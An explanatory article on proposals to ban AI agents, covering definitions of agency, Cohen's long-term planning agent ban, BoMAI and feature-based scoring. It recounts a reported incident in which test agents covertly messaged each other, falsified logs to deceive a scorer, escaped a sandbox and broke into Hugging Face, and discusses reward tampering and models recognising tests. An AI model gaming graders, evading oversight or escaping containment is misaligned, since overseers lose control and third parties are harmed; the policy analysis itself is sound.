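# Which AI systems a ban on building agents would cover, and whether it would reach large language models

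## The proposal to ban agents and the systems in dispute

A ban on building AI agents is a proposed legal rule that would forbid developers to create some class of artificial intelligence systems that act on their own. In the broadest sense, an agent is a system that selects actions to pursue a goal. Most products now called agents are ordinary software built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write and run programs, operate a web browser or buy things. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes them as systems that independently take actions to pursue complex goals over time, use outside tools and work under limited human oversight.

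The case for banning the most capable agents, rather than only supervising them, rests on a fear of losing control. A system that pursues a goal competently may use means nobody wanted and may obstruct people trying to stop it. A ban would have to specify which systems developers could no longer build. The broad definition of an agent is not enough, because it、includes a thermostat, which selects actions (turning the heat on or off) in pursuit of a goal (20 degrees), and nobody proposes to ban thermostats. Whether a chatbot that only answers questions counts as an agent depends on whether writing a sentence is an action and whether the program has a goal.

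Proposals to prohibit agents differ in which systems they cover. In a 2024 article in the journal *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues targeted sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects to systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that regulators measure how much agency a system has and set a maximum, above which development or deployment would have to stop.

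These rules would forbid different things. Software that plans a company's shipping ten years ahead might count as a long-term planner even if it never writes code, while a program that writes and runs its own scripts to finish a ten-minute job would not. Some people who fear powerful agents do not object to all agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that narrow agents, such as those that drive cars, might operate safely if limits on their capabilities keep the risk of losing control small enough.

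### Models, training and scaffolds

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Given a passage, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce writing, ordinary software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage, feeds the longer passage back into the model, and repeats.

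The first stage of training is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour, in this case human writing. At each position *t* in a document, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual token. It then adjusts the weights to raise log *p*(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the log-probability that the model assigns to that token given the preceding tokens. A model with only this training is called a base model. A base model given a question may answer it or may continue with more questions, since human writing contains many lists of questions.

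Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system to choose outputs that earn a higher reward score, without a recording to copy. The model attempts a task, some procedure grades the attempt (for example, a test suite runs the code or a second model rates the answer), and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the average score over the model's own attempts. The difference from imitation matters when drafting a ban, because RL can teach a model any method the grader rewards, including methods that no person ever demonstrated. Developers commonly use both. A reasoning model, for instance, is an LLM that writes out lengthy working before it answers, usually after RL on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

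By itself, the model can only return text. To affect anything else it needs tool access, which is permission for its output to run code, browse, send messages or otherwise act on other systems. A scaffold puts this into practice. It is an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model names and feeds back the results. To fix a bug, for example, the scaffold sends the model a description of the bug and a list of available commands. The model returns text that names a command, perhaps one to open a file. The scaffold runs the command, appends the file's contents to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps.

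A model is the trained network, and a system is that model together with its scaffold, tools and interface. One customer can use a model through a chat window while another uses the same model through a command line. Gardhouse and colleagues call agents composite systems for this reason, and they point out that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once somebody else has put the model into a particular architecture with its own tools. A ban on agent systems would leave the underlying models on sale, whereas a ban on the models would also remove the chat products built on them.

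### The break-in at Hugging Face

The question became pressing in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data behind the target's defences. According to OpenAI's technical report, it ran an unreleased research model and its GPT-5.6 Sol model "harnessed as agents" in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no route to the open internet. The sandbox had tools such as a command line, a browser and a package installer, and OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

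The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and an investigator from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Some of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They shared a package repository called Artifactory, and from 8 July they left messages for each other there in the names of directories they created. Roughly 1,200 agents, all supposedly isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

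Within hours, the agents had reverse-engineered the method for generating flags, which gave them the answer to any of their tasks. In their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read each run's transcript and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they did not just submit the answers. METR believes OpenAI never implemented such a check, so submitting them would have worked. Large groups of agents instead tried to deceive the scorer. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier target, others tried to falsify logs, and one agent gave the rest hundreds of assignments. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

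The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents took part. METR concluded that its main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answer keys. According to OpenAI, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, and uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose more credentials. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production dataset-server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

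The numbers are uncertain because the investigators' data missed a small part of the activity, and there was so much data that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI stresses that the research model was a prototype it never meant to release, and that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the behaviour. Still, both reports support the basic sequence of events.

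It is hard to say which part of this a ban on agents would have forbidden. It might have covered the weights of the two models, or the training, because agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory during training runs since May. OpenAI reports that the research model's training overlapped with that period. Other candidates are the scaffold, the command line and package installer, and the decision to launch tens of thousands of agents at once with safeguards off.

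### What the law prohibits so far

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have prohibited building AI agents as such. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the term "AI agent" has no legal definition and that agents are not a separate category under the Act, the EU's main AI law. The Act's general rules for AI systems and models apply to them, including prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Those prohibitions concern what an AI does to people, whatever its design.

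Newer measures mostly assume that companies will build agents and try to set rules for them. In May 2026 three Chinese authorities issued guidelines that define agents by a list of capacities. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines call for safety and controllability while promoting agents in 19 kinds of application. A discussion draft from US Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would require large online platforms to admit independent agents that act for consumers, according to Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). In November the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would let consumers choose whether to confirm each contract an agent proposes, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

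The nearest thing to a ban on building agents is an American bill to ban superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Sanders's office justified it partly by citing the Hugging Face break-in and incidents at Anthropic and Meta, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It would also cover systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

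Both parts of the ban depend on how capable a system is. A weak agent would remain legal, while a system with human-level abilities across many fields could be illegal even if it only answered questions. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. It was still in committee in autumn 2026, when Tom's Guide covered it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

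Even the power to halt a running AI system is rare. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping them in only seven.

### Seven systems in dispute

Any legal definition of an agent has to sort actual software into the permitted and the forbidden. Seven kinds of system make useful test cases, because plausible definitions disagree about them:

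1. A base model with public weights, which anyone can download, run and modify.
2. A chat assistant, an LLM with further training in following instructions, which replies in a chat window and has no tools.
3. A reasoning model that has had RL on long tasks but that its developer serves without tools, so that it can only return text.
4. A coding agent, which puts this same reasoning model in a scaffold with a command line.
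5. The scaffold program alone, with no model attached.
6. A forecasting oracle (an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions), which returns probabilities of future events and nothing else.
7. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos that each user of a platform sees and whose training rewards long-run engagement.

The reasoning model and the coding agent have the same weights and differ only in the software around them, so a rule about training treats them alike, while a rule about tools distinguishes between them. Without the model, the coding agent's scaffold is conventional software that no one would call intelligent. The recommender doesn't have to contain a language model and never writes text, but it constantly makes choices to increase a score.

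Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers harmless systems and under-inclusive if it misses dangerous ones. A law against any system whose training rewards results over a long period would cover the recommender, and a reader who thinks recommenders do no serious harm would call that law over-inclusive. A law against LLMs with access to a command line would not cover the recommender, and a reader who thinks it dangerous to steer millions of people towards whatever keeps them scrolling would call that law under-inclusive.

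Either complaint assumes a view about which danger the law is meant to prevent, and a legislature worried about mass manipulation will draw the line in a different place from one worried about losing control of AI. A single rule can also have both faults. The law about command lines would miss the recommender and also cover a homework helper that runs ten lines of arithmetic in a sealed sandbox.

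## A ban defined by long-term planning

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) offers a detailed proposal for a legislature worried mainly about losing control of AI. The article, published in *Science*, argues that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs) and should strictly control the resources for building them. Michael Cohen, the lead author, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors are Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. When an earlier paper of his came out, Cohen asked whether policymakers could write laws to ensure that nobody ever deploys advanced RL agents (quoted in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*), and the 2024 article is in effect his answer.

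### What counts as a long-term planning agent

To count as an LTPA, an algorithm must be "designed to produce plans". When it compares two plans, it must also "prefer" the one that looks "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Cohen accepted this definition when an interviewer read it out on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in September 2024.

"Designed to" refers to what the developer set out to make. An engineer who writes a program to schedule a factory for the next ten years has clearly designed a planner. With RL, the engineer designs a training procedure, and any ability to plan appears in the weights. Cohen clearly means to include this case, since he calls RL agents with long horizons the central example of LTPAs in current research. Choosing a training objective that rewards long-run results therefore has to count as designing a planner.

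To "produce plans" could mean writing out a list of steps or having a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Many RL agents have a policy and never write a list, so covering Cohen's central example again requires the broader reading. A chess program that looks twenty moves ahead qualifies under either reading.

The condition that the algorithm must "prefer" plans for their expected results excludes most ordinary software. A thermostat doesn't compare plans, and a forecasting oracle predicts outcomes without ranking plans. A system that imitates human writing can produce a ten-year business plan, but it writes what a person might have written, regardless of how the plan would affect the business. Cohen would exempt pure imitators of humans for roughly this reason.

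A "given goal" can be an instruction, a formula or a reward signal. The phrase becomes ambiguous when a system learns the wrong goal. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* describes a game character rewarded for reaching a star. The star is always at the right-hand side of the screen, so the character may learn to run right instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. If "given" means "assigned by the developer", a lawyer could argue that the character pursues no given goal. Reading the phrase as "some particular goal" avoids the problem.

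The "long time horizon" is not defined by a number. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* distinguishes planners that look ahead a fixed number of stages, planners that plan to go on forever, and planners that look ahead until a task is done, however long that takes. For example, a robot of the last kind finds its way to a room without planning what it will do after it arrives. An agent that looks only one step ahead is called myopic. A legal rule could count steps or clock time, and the choice matters because a coding agent may take thousands of steps in an hour, while software that waters a field may take a hundred in a season.

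Finally, the prohibition covers only sufficiently capable LTPAs, meaning those that might escape human control and take over infrastructure. Under the article's test, a system is "dangerously capable" if its training used enough resources that it might have such abilities. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) quotes this test and notes that the article does not specify how many resources are enough. Software that plans a company's shipping ten years ahead is an LTPA, but it would stay legal unless it met this test.

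### The argument for prohibition

The case for the ban, as Cohen makes it in print and in interviews, runs as follows:

1. A capable maximiser of long-run reward gains by removing people's power over that reward.
2. A sufficiently capable one could succeed.
3. Tests of such a system are either dangerous or uninformative.
4. So nobody should build one until there is some other way to establish that it is safe.

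The claim about reward builds on *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). In the paper's example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an RL agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on what the camera sees, because the two have always matched. A rational agent might test this, for example by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward follows the card, the best plan is to keep the card there and prevent anyone from taking it away. The chance of interference never falls quite to zero, so the agent always has a use for more energy and more security, which is the basis for Cohen's argument that such an agent could cause human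 extinction.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as people do and gather information when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. It must not rule out the camera hypothesis from the start, and it must lose fairly little by experimenting on its inputs. It must also have some available course of action that would defeat human control.

The *Science* article extends the conclusion from RL agents to long-term planning agents (LTPAs). A planner with a fixed goal has no reward signal to tamper with, but it will still do better at most long-term goals if nobody can switch it off. AI researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals are likely to seek power because power helps with nearly any goal.

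The strength of the incentive depends on the agent's design. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, examines when an RL agent gains by tampering with its reward process and describes designs that avoid the incentive. Cohen doesn't claim that every LTPA is dangerous either. He told the Center for AI Policy that some would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody has a solid understanding of which ones those are or how to make them. The ban therefore deliberately covers some LTPAs that would be benign.

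### Do trained systems want reward?

A more basic objection is that a trained system need not pursue reward at all. The training software uses the reward, but the system need not represent it, just as a breeder can pick the best dog from each litter without any dog knowing about the breeding programme. On this view, RL selects systems that behave in rewarded ways, but what they end up pursuing is an open question. The usual example is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, though many people have no particular interest in having as many as possible.

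Cohen's main reply, in the Hear This Idea interview, concerns agents that face new tasks. An agent placed in an unfamiliar video game has to learn what counts as success from something, such as the score on the screen. Whatever it treats as evidence about its goal functions as reward, so the agent has a reason to interfere with that evidence. Cohen also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person could without trying to. He considers evolution a slow and clumsy optimiser that learns only from real lives and has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas an RL algorithm can train on imagined situations.

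This reply is convincing for general agents that keep learning what their goals are. It is weaker for a system whose objective is fixed when training ends, and Cohen allows that a narrowly trained chess program might in effect just want to win at chess. Even if the objection is right, a system that ended up with some other long-term goal would still do better if nobody could switch it off, so the broader claim about LTPAs still holds. The argument is less certain, though, because nobody can tell from the reward function what the finished system will pursue, or whether its aims will reach far enough into the future for power to be worth having.

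The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 looked for the mechanism that scored them, and many tried to deceive it. That resembles the predicted behaviour on a small scale, but they were trying to pass a task, which is very different from seizing a reward signal and defending it indefinitely.

### Could such an agent succeed?

This part of the argument is close to true by definition, because the ban covers only agents capable enough to succeed. The difficulty is recognising them in advance. Cohen thinks the necessary level of capability depends on the surroundings: people might build a world in which escaping control takes great intelligence, or drift unknowingly into one where a system barely smarter than a human could escape. The July break-in showed that agents can already escape a sandbox, but it was far from a takeover, since Hugging Face stopped it. Osogami adds that an agent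 may owe much of its planning ability to computation at run time, which a test based on training resources would not count.

### What a test can show

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, describes a dilemma for regulators. Testing whether an agent would seize control if it could might require giving it a real chance to do so. A sandbox removes that danger only while the agent mistakes it for the real world. An agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave, because it will reach the real world only if it passes. Cohen expects sandbox tests to work on weaker agents, perhaps for years, and then to fail on the first agent that recognises the sandbox. Hundreds of papers could by then have shown that the technique works, but their results would not apply to that agent.

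OpenAI's test in July 2026 supports part of Cohen's account, since it was dangerous and the agents behaved with an examiner in mind. The agents failed, and their failure revealed a great deal about what they would do. This does not contradict Cohen, who argues that a pass would be uninformative.

Researchers can measure whether models notice that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, usually by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in an evaluation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this rate rose during an experimental OpenAI training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a large increase after reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without any training against scheming, so the ability apparently developed alongside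 general competence.

Later measurements vary with the setting. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, from single chat replies to step-by-step control of a robot. Where the reasoning was visible, models wrote that they suspected a test in 19% of the single-reply episodes and 6% of the robot-control ones, and most of those cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its environments. Both counts are probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

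A model's suspicion that it is being tested only spoils the test if it changes the model's behavior, and the findings on this conflict. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the *SayDo* episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But across the whole experiment, suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model considered that it might be correct to refuse an instruction to pour, decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

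*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed results on whether thoughts about being tested change a model's behavior. In the work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models trained on documents about the design of evaluations scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so testers could not have detected the problem by reading the models' reasoning.

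Researchers may be able to escape the dilemma by altering a model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites similar experiments in which the intervention changed whether models complied with harmful requests. But to rely on these methods, a regulator would need to know that they had removed every trace of recognition from a system more capable than any the testers had practised on. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than Cohen's: passing a test already provides less assurance than it appears to, and will probably provide even less as models improve.

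Going from there to a ban also requires deciding who bears the burden of proof, and Cohen puts it on the developer. He admits that the rule would stop some systems that would have been safe, and he is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary around the dangerous ones. Someone who thinks dangerous LTPAs are decades away, or that safe ones would be enormously valuable, may consider that too great a loss. Cohen answers that governments should relax the rule once better theory lets them be confident that particular designs are safe.

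### An agent that plans inside a box

Cohen has worked on one such design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), described in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. If the operator doesn't press the button, the episode ends at a time limit.

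Each episode *i* has *m* steps. At step *j*, BoMAI follows the policy that maximises

E[ r_(i,j) + r_(i,j+1) + … + r_(i,m−1) | everything observed so far ],

which is the expected reward for the rest of the current episode. Rewards from later episodes do not enter the sum. BoMAI learns from all its earlier episodes, so it may come to know a great deal about the outside world. But by the time its actions can affect that world, the rewards it is maximising are already settled, and taking over would gain it nothing. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from them. These become rarer over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor.

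The camera problem arises here too. The reward is stored in the computer's memory, and BoMAI might hypothesize that the stored number is what counts. Under that hypothesis, it could gain by tricking the operator into having someone alter the memory after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI has no experience that could refute the hypothesis.

The proposed remedy is to bias BoMAI against such world-models. BoMAI gives each world-model a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs to predict events during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen, so a small β favours the one that treats it as frozen. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless world-models approaches 1.

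The proof assumes that accurate but harmful models always need more memory than the true one, and it covers only the long run. The follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), makes only informal claims about the period before that and concedes that BoMAI "is not practical". The algorithm would have to simulate the entire world many times. Even a workable version would appeal to few companies, because everything it produced would have to pass through a person in a sealed room.

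BoMAI meets every part of the LTPA definition except perhaps the last. It ranks plans by expected reward, as its designers intended. It would presumably fall outside the ban with one-hour episodes and inside it with year-long ones, although the sealed room serves the same purpose in both cases.

If the version with one-hour episodes were connected to the internet, the definition would still exclude it, because its horizon would still be an hour. But Cohen warned in the Hear This Idea interview that an agent concerned only with the next hour might find a way to break the clock that ends the hour. He concluded that a safe horizon depends on how long it takes to break the clock, which may be much less time than it takes to conquer the world. BoMAI's safety comes from the short horizon and the locked door together, so a rule based only on the length of the horizon would not account for this risk.

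### The recommender and the coding agent

A recommender system that a platform trains for long-run engagement fits the definition. Its developers gave it a goal, the engagement score, that rewards results over weeks or months. It picks a video now partly for the predicted effect on what the user does later. It outputs a single item at a time and never produces a plan, but excluding it for that reason would exclude many RL agents too. The recommender is therefore an LTPA, and it remains legal only because choosing videos does not give it the means to escape human control. A recommender trained only to predict the next click would be myopic and fall outside the definition, even if it did its users the same harm.

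The coding agent is harder to classify. Its developer used RL on long tasks, it can write out steps and weigh alternatives, and the user gives it a goal. But fixing a bug has a natural end, and the agent doesn't need to plan beyond it. The horizon depends on the user's task, so the same weights in the same scaffold might plan twenty minutes ahead to fix a bug, or a year ahead to keep a web business profitable for that long. A rule for developers would have to be based on the longest horizon the system can handle competently, or on the tasks in its training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also had a goal with a natural end, retrieving a flag, so on a strict reading they might not have been LTPAs.

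The definition depends on how a system chooses between plans, not on what its output can affect, so the answer is the same for the reasoning model without tools as for the coding agent with a command line. There is some logic to this, because Cohen and colleagues put BoMAI in a sealed room even though it only prints text.

The remaining test systems mostly fall outside this ban. The scaffold program makes no predictions on its own, the forecasting oracle does not rank plans, and the base model imitates text. A chat assistant is close to myopic if its training graded one reply at a time.

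### Planners that nobody designed

Read literally, a ban on systems "designed to" plan would not cover a system that learned to plan without its developer intending it. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced humans, who save for retirement. Reinforcement learning on short tasks might likewise produce a system whose aims carry over from one task to the next. A developer could also deny having intended to build a planner.

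Dropping the design clause would repair the ban by extending it to any capable system that actually plans over a long horizon, but someone would then have to find out which systems do. By Cohen's own argument, a sufficiently capable planner might hide its planning during tests. The design clause avoids this problem because an inspector can check the training objective, the reward records and the length of the training tasks before anyone runs the finished system.

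A workable statute would probably define design by those facts and ignore the developer's intentions. Cohen leans this way in the Center for AI Policy interview, where he suggests that regulators estimate the resources and training regime a dangerous agent would require. Such a rule would cover a company that trains a system for year-long results and sells it as an assistant. It would miss a long-term planner that emerged from training on short tasks, because its training records would contain nothing about long-term goals.

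## Definitions by listed features, in research and in law

A law could classify a finished system by whether it has the features people associate with agents, rather than by its training records. This is the most common way to define an agent. The definition lists several features, each a matter of degree, and a system with more of them counts as more agentic.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces such lists to the 1990s, before LLMs existed. A 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig listed the features of an agent: operating autonomously, perceiving its environment, persisting over time, adapting to change, and pursuing goals. In the same year, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become "a noise term".

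Companies still disagree about what an agent is. The AI company Anthropic defines it as a system in which an LLM directs its own process and its use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that an LLM decide an application's control flow, meaning which part of the program runs next. A help-desk program in which a model sorts each email into "refunds" or "repairs" is an agent by LangChain's definition but probably not by Anthropic's.

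### Four features and seven systems

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed an influential list in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, restate its four features roughly as follows:

- Underspecification: the system can accomplish a goal without precise instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: its actions can affect the world with little or no human mediation.
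- Goal-directedness: it acts as if it were pursuing a particular objective.
- Long-term planning: it solves problems by reasoning about how to approach them, making plans and carrying them out step by step.

The words "as if" in the third feature allow an observer to judge a system by its behaviour alone, without settling the dispute about whether a trained system really has goals. Despite its name, the fourth feature requires steps but no long horizon, so a twenty-minute plan to fix a bug would count. This makes it easier to satisfy than the definition of a long-term planning agent in the *Science* proposal.

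Suppose a regulator gives each test system 0 for a feature it lacks, 1 for one it has in part and 2 for one it has strongly. Plausible scores would be:

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat assistant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reasoning model without tools | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
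| Coding agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Scaffold alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasting oracle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommender system | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Individual scores are debatable. The recommender gets 0 for planning because it picks one item at a time, but its training rewards long-run engagement, so someone else might give it 1. The coding agent's ranking is the least debatable, because no other system scores higher on any feature.

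The reasoning model and the recommender both score 6, although the reasoning model can plan but cannot act, and the recommender acts on millions of people without writing a plan. The list does not determine which is more agentic. If the regulator counts directness twice, the recommender scores higher, by 8 to 6, and if the regulator counts planning twice, the reasoning model scores higher by the same margin. In mathematical terms, the list gives only a partial order. One system ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the weights.

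Even with agreed weights, a ban based on the list needs a cut-off. Banning systems that total 8 or more would cover only the coding agent. A cut-off of 6 would add the reasoning model and the recommender, and a cut-off of 3 would also add the chat assistant. The legislature could also require a score of at least 1 on every feature, which would again leave only the coding agent. But a developer could then avoid the ban by removing a single feature, for example by making a person click "approve" before each command, even if that person doesn't read the commands.

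### How the AI Agent Index chose its products

The AI Agent Index is a public database of agent products. Casper and colleagues compiled the first edition, which describes the market at the end of 2024. They included only systems with a meaningfully higher degree of agency, on Chan's four features, than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could hold open-ended conversations and search the web. They also left out language models themselves and most frameworks for building agents. Sixty-seven systems qualified.

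Casper and colleagues found that many customer-service systems marketed as "agentic" did not meet their criteria. They also excluded programs that only propose fixes for reported software problems, because these could not do a diverse range of tasks. The coding agent among the seven test systems would therefore qualify only if its developer let it do more than propose such fixes.

The base model and the bare scaffold would not qualify for the Index because it covers complete systems, and the chat assistant would not qualify because it is no more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. It is less clear whether the reasoning model would qualify. A final rule let the editors add systems at their discretion, and they used it for products that leading companies had announced but not yet released, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

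This kind of judgment is acceptable in a database. But if a statute defined its cut-off by comparison with ChatGPT-4o, courts would have to establish what that chatbot could do and decide how much more agency is "meaningfully" more. Developers would have to guess what the courts would decide before building anything.

The newest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), changed the criteria substantially. It requires four features: autonomy, goal complexity, direct interaction with the environment through tools, and generality, which means handling loosely specified instructions and adapting to new tasks. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a product had to show all four by 31 December 2025, pass at least one impact test and pass every practicality test. The impact tests concern public interest and the importance of the product or its developer, and the practicality tests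 include whether the public can obtain the product. Thirty products qualified.

The Index fell from 67 agents to 30 because its editors wanted detailed entries on widely used products, not because agents became rarer. An obscure agent with unrestricted access to a command line could be excluded for having too few users, and OpenAI's unreleased research model would have been excluded because it was not publicly available. A regulator worried about losing control of AI could therefore borrow the Index's four features but would have to discard its tests of impact and practicality.

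The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the thirty products show "frontier levels" of autonomy, and that only four of those 13 disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. A ban that used the Index's entry requirements would cover all thirty, while one that applied only to systems with frontier autonomy would cover 13.

### Profiles and minimum requirements

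*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, proposes a list of four dimensions meant for governance: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment, so it resembles Chan's directness of impact. Generality, which Chan's list lacks, separates a self-driving taxi from a chat assistant that can attempt most office work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each dimension separately and present the grades together as an "agentic profile", which shows differences that a total would hide. The taxi has high autonomy and efficacy but low generality, and the chat assistant has roughly the reverse.

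Efficacy depends on where a system runs. The coding agent has little efficacy in a sealed sandbox and a great deal on a live server, although its weights and scaffold are the same in both. An assessor who graded OpenAI's agents before the July test would have scored their efficacy as low because they were in a sandbox, and that score would have been out of date as soon as the agents found a way out.

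Bent goes further towards a legal test by putting minimum requirements in front of the graded dimensions. To be an agent at all, a system must:

1. change its environment in a lasting and measurable way;
2. pursue goals through planning and action over several steps, with goals that adapt to the environment;
3. keep and update a picture of the environment that persists between interactions.

Only systems that pass all three receive grades, on environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence.

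These requirements exclude the thermostat, which has a fixed target and no plan. They also exclude the forecasting oracle and the reasoning model without tools, because neither changes anything outside its own output. They probably exclude the recommender too, since Bent says optimisation alone is not enough.

The coding agent clearly meets the first two requirements but may not meet the third. Its scaffold keeps a running record, so the picture persists from one command to the next. But if "interactions" means separate sessions with a user, a coding agent that forgets everything at the end of each session is not an agent. Bent wrote the framework to help researchers describe their systems, and it may serve that purpose well. If a ban used the third requirement under that reading, a developer could avoid the ban by wiping a system's memory after each session, even if the system could do a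 lot of damage in one session.

### Prohibiting only the highest levels

Some proposals accept that agency comes in degrees and would prohibit only the top of the scale. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face take this position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which they published more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into their company. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls:

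1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between branches that a programmer wrote.
3. The model chooses which functions to run and with what inputs.
4. The model decides whether the program continues and what step comes next.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

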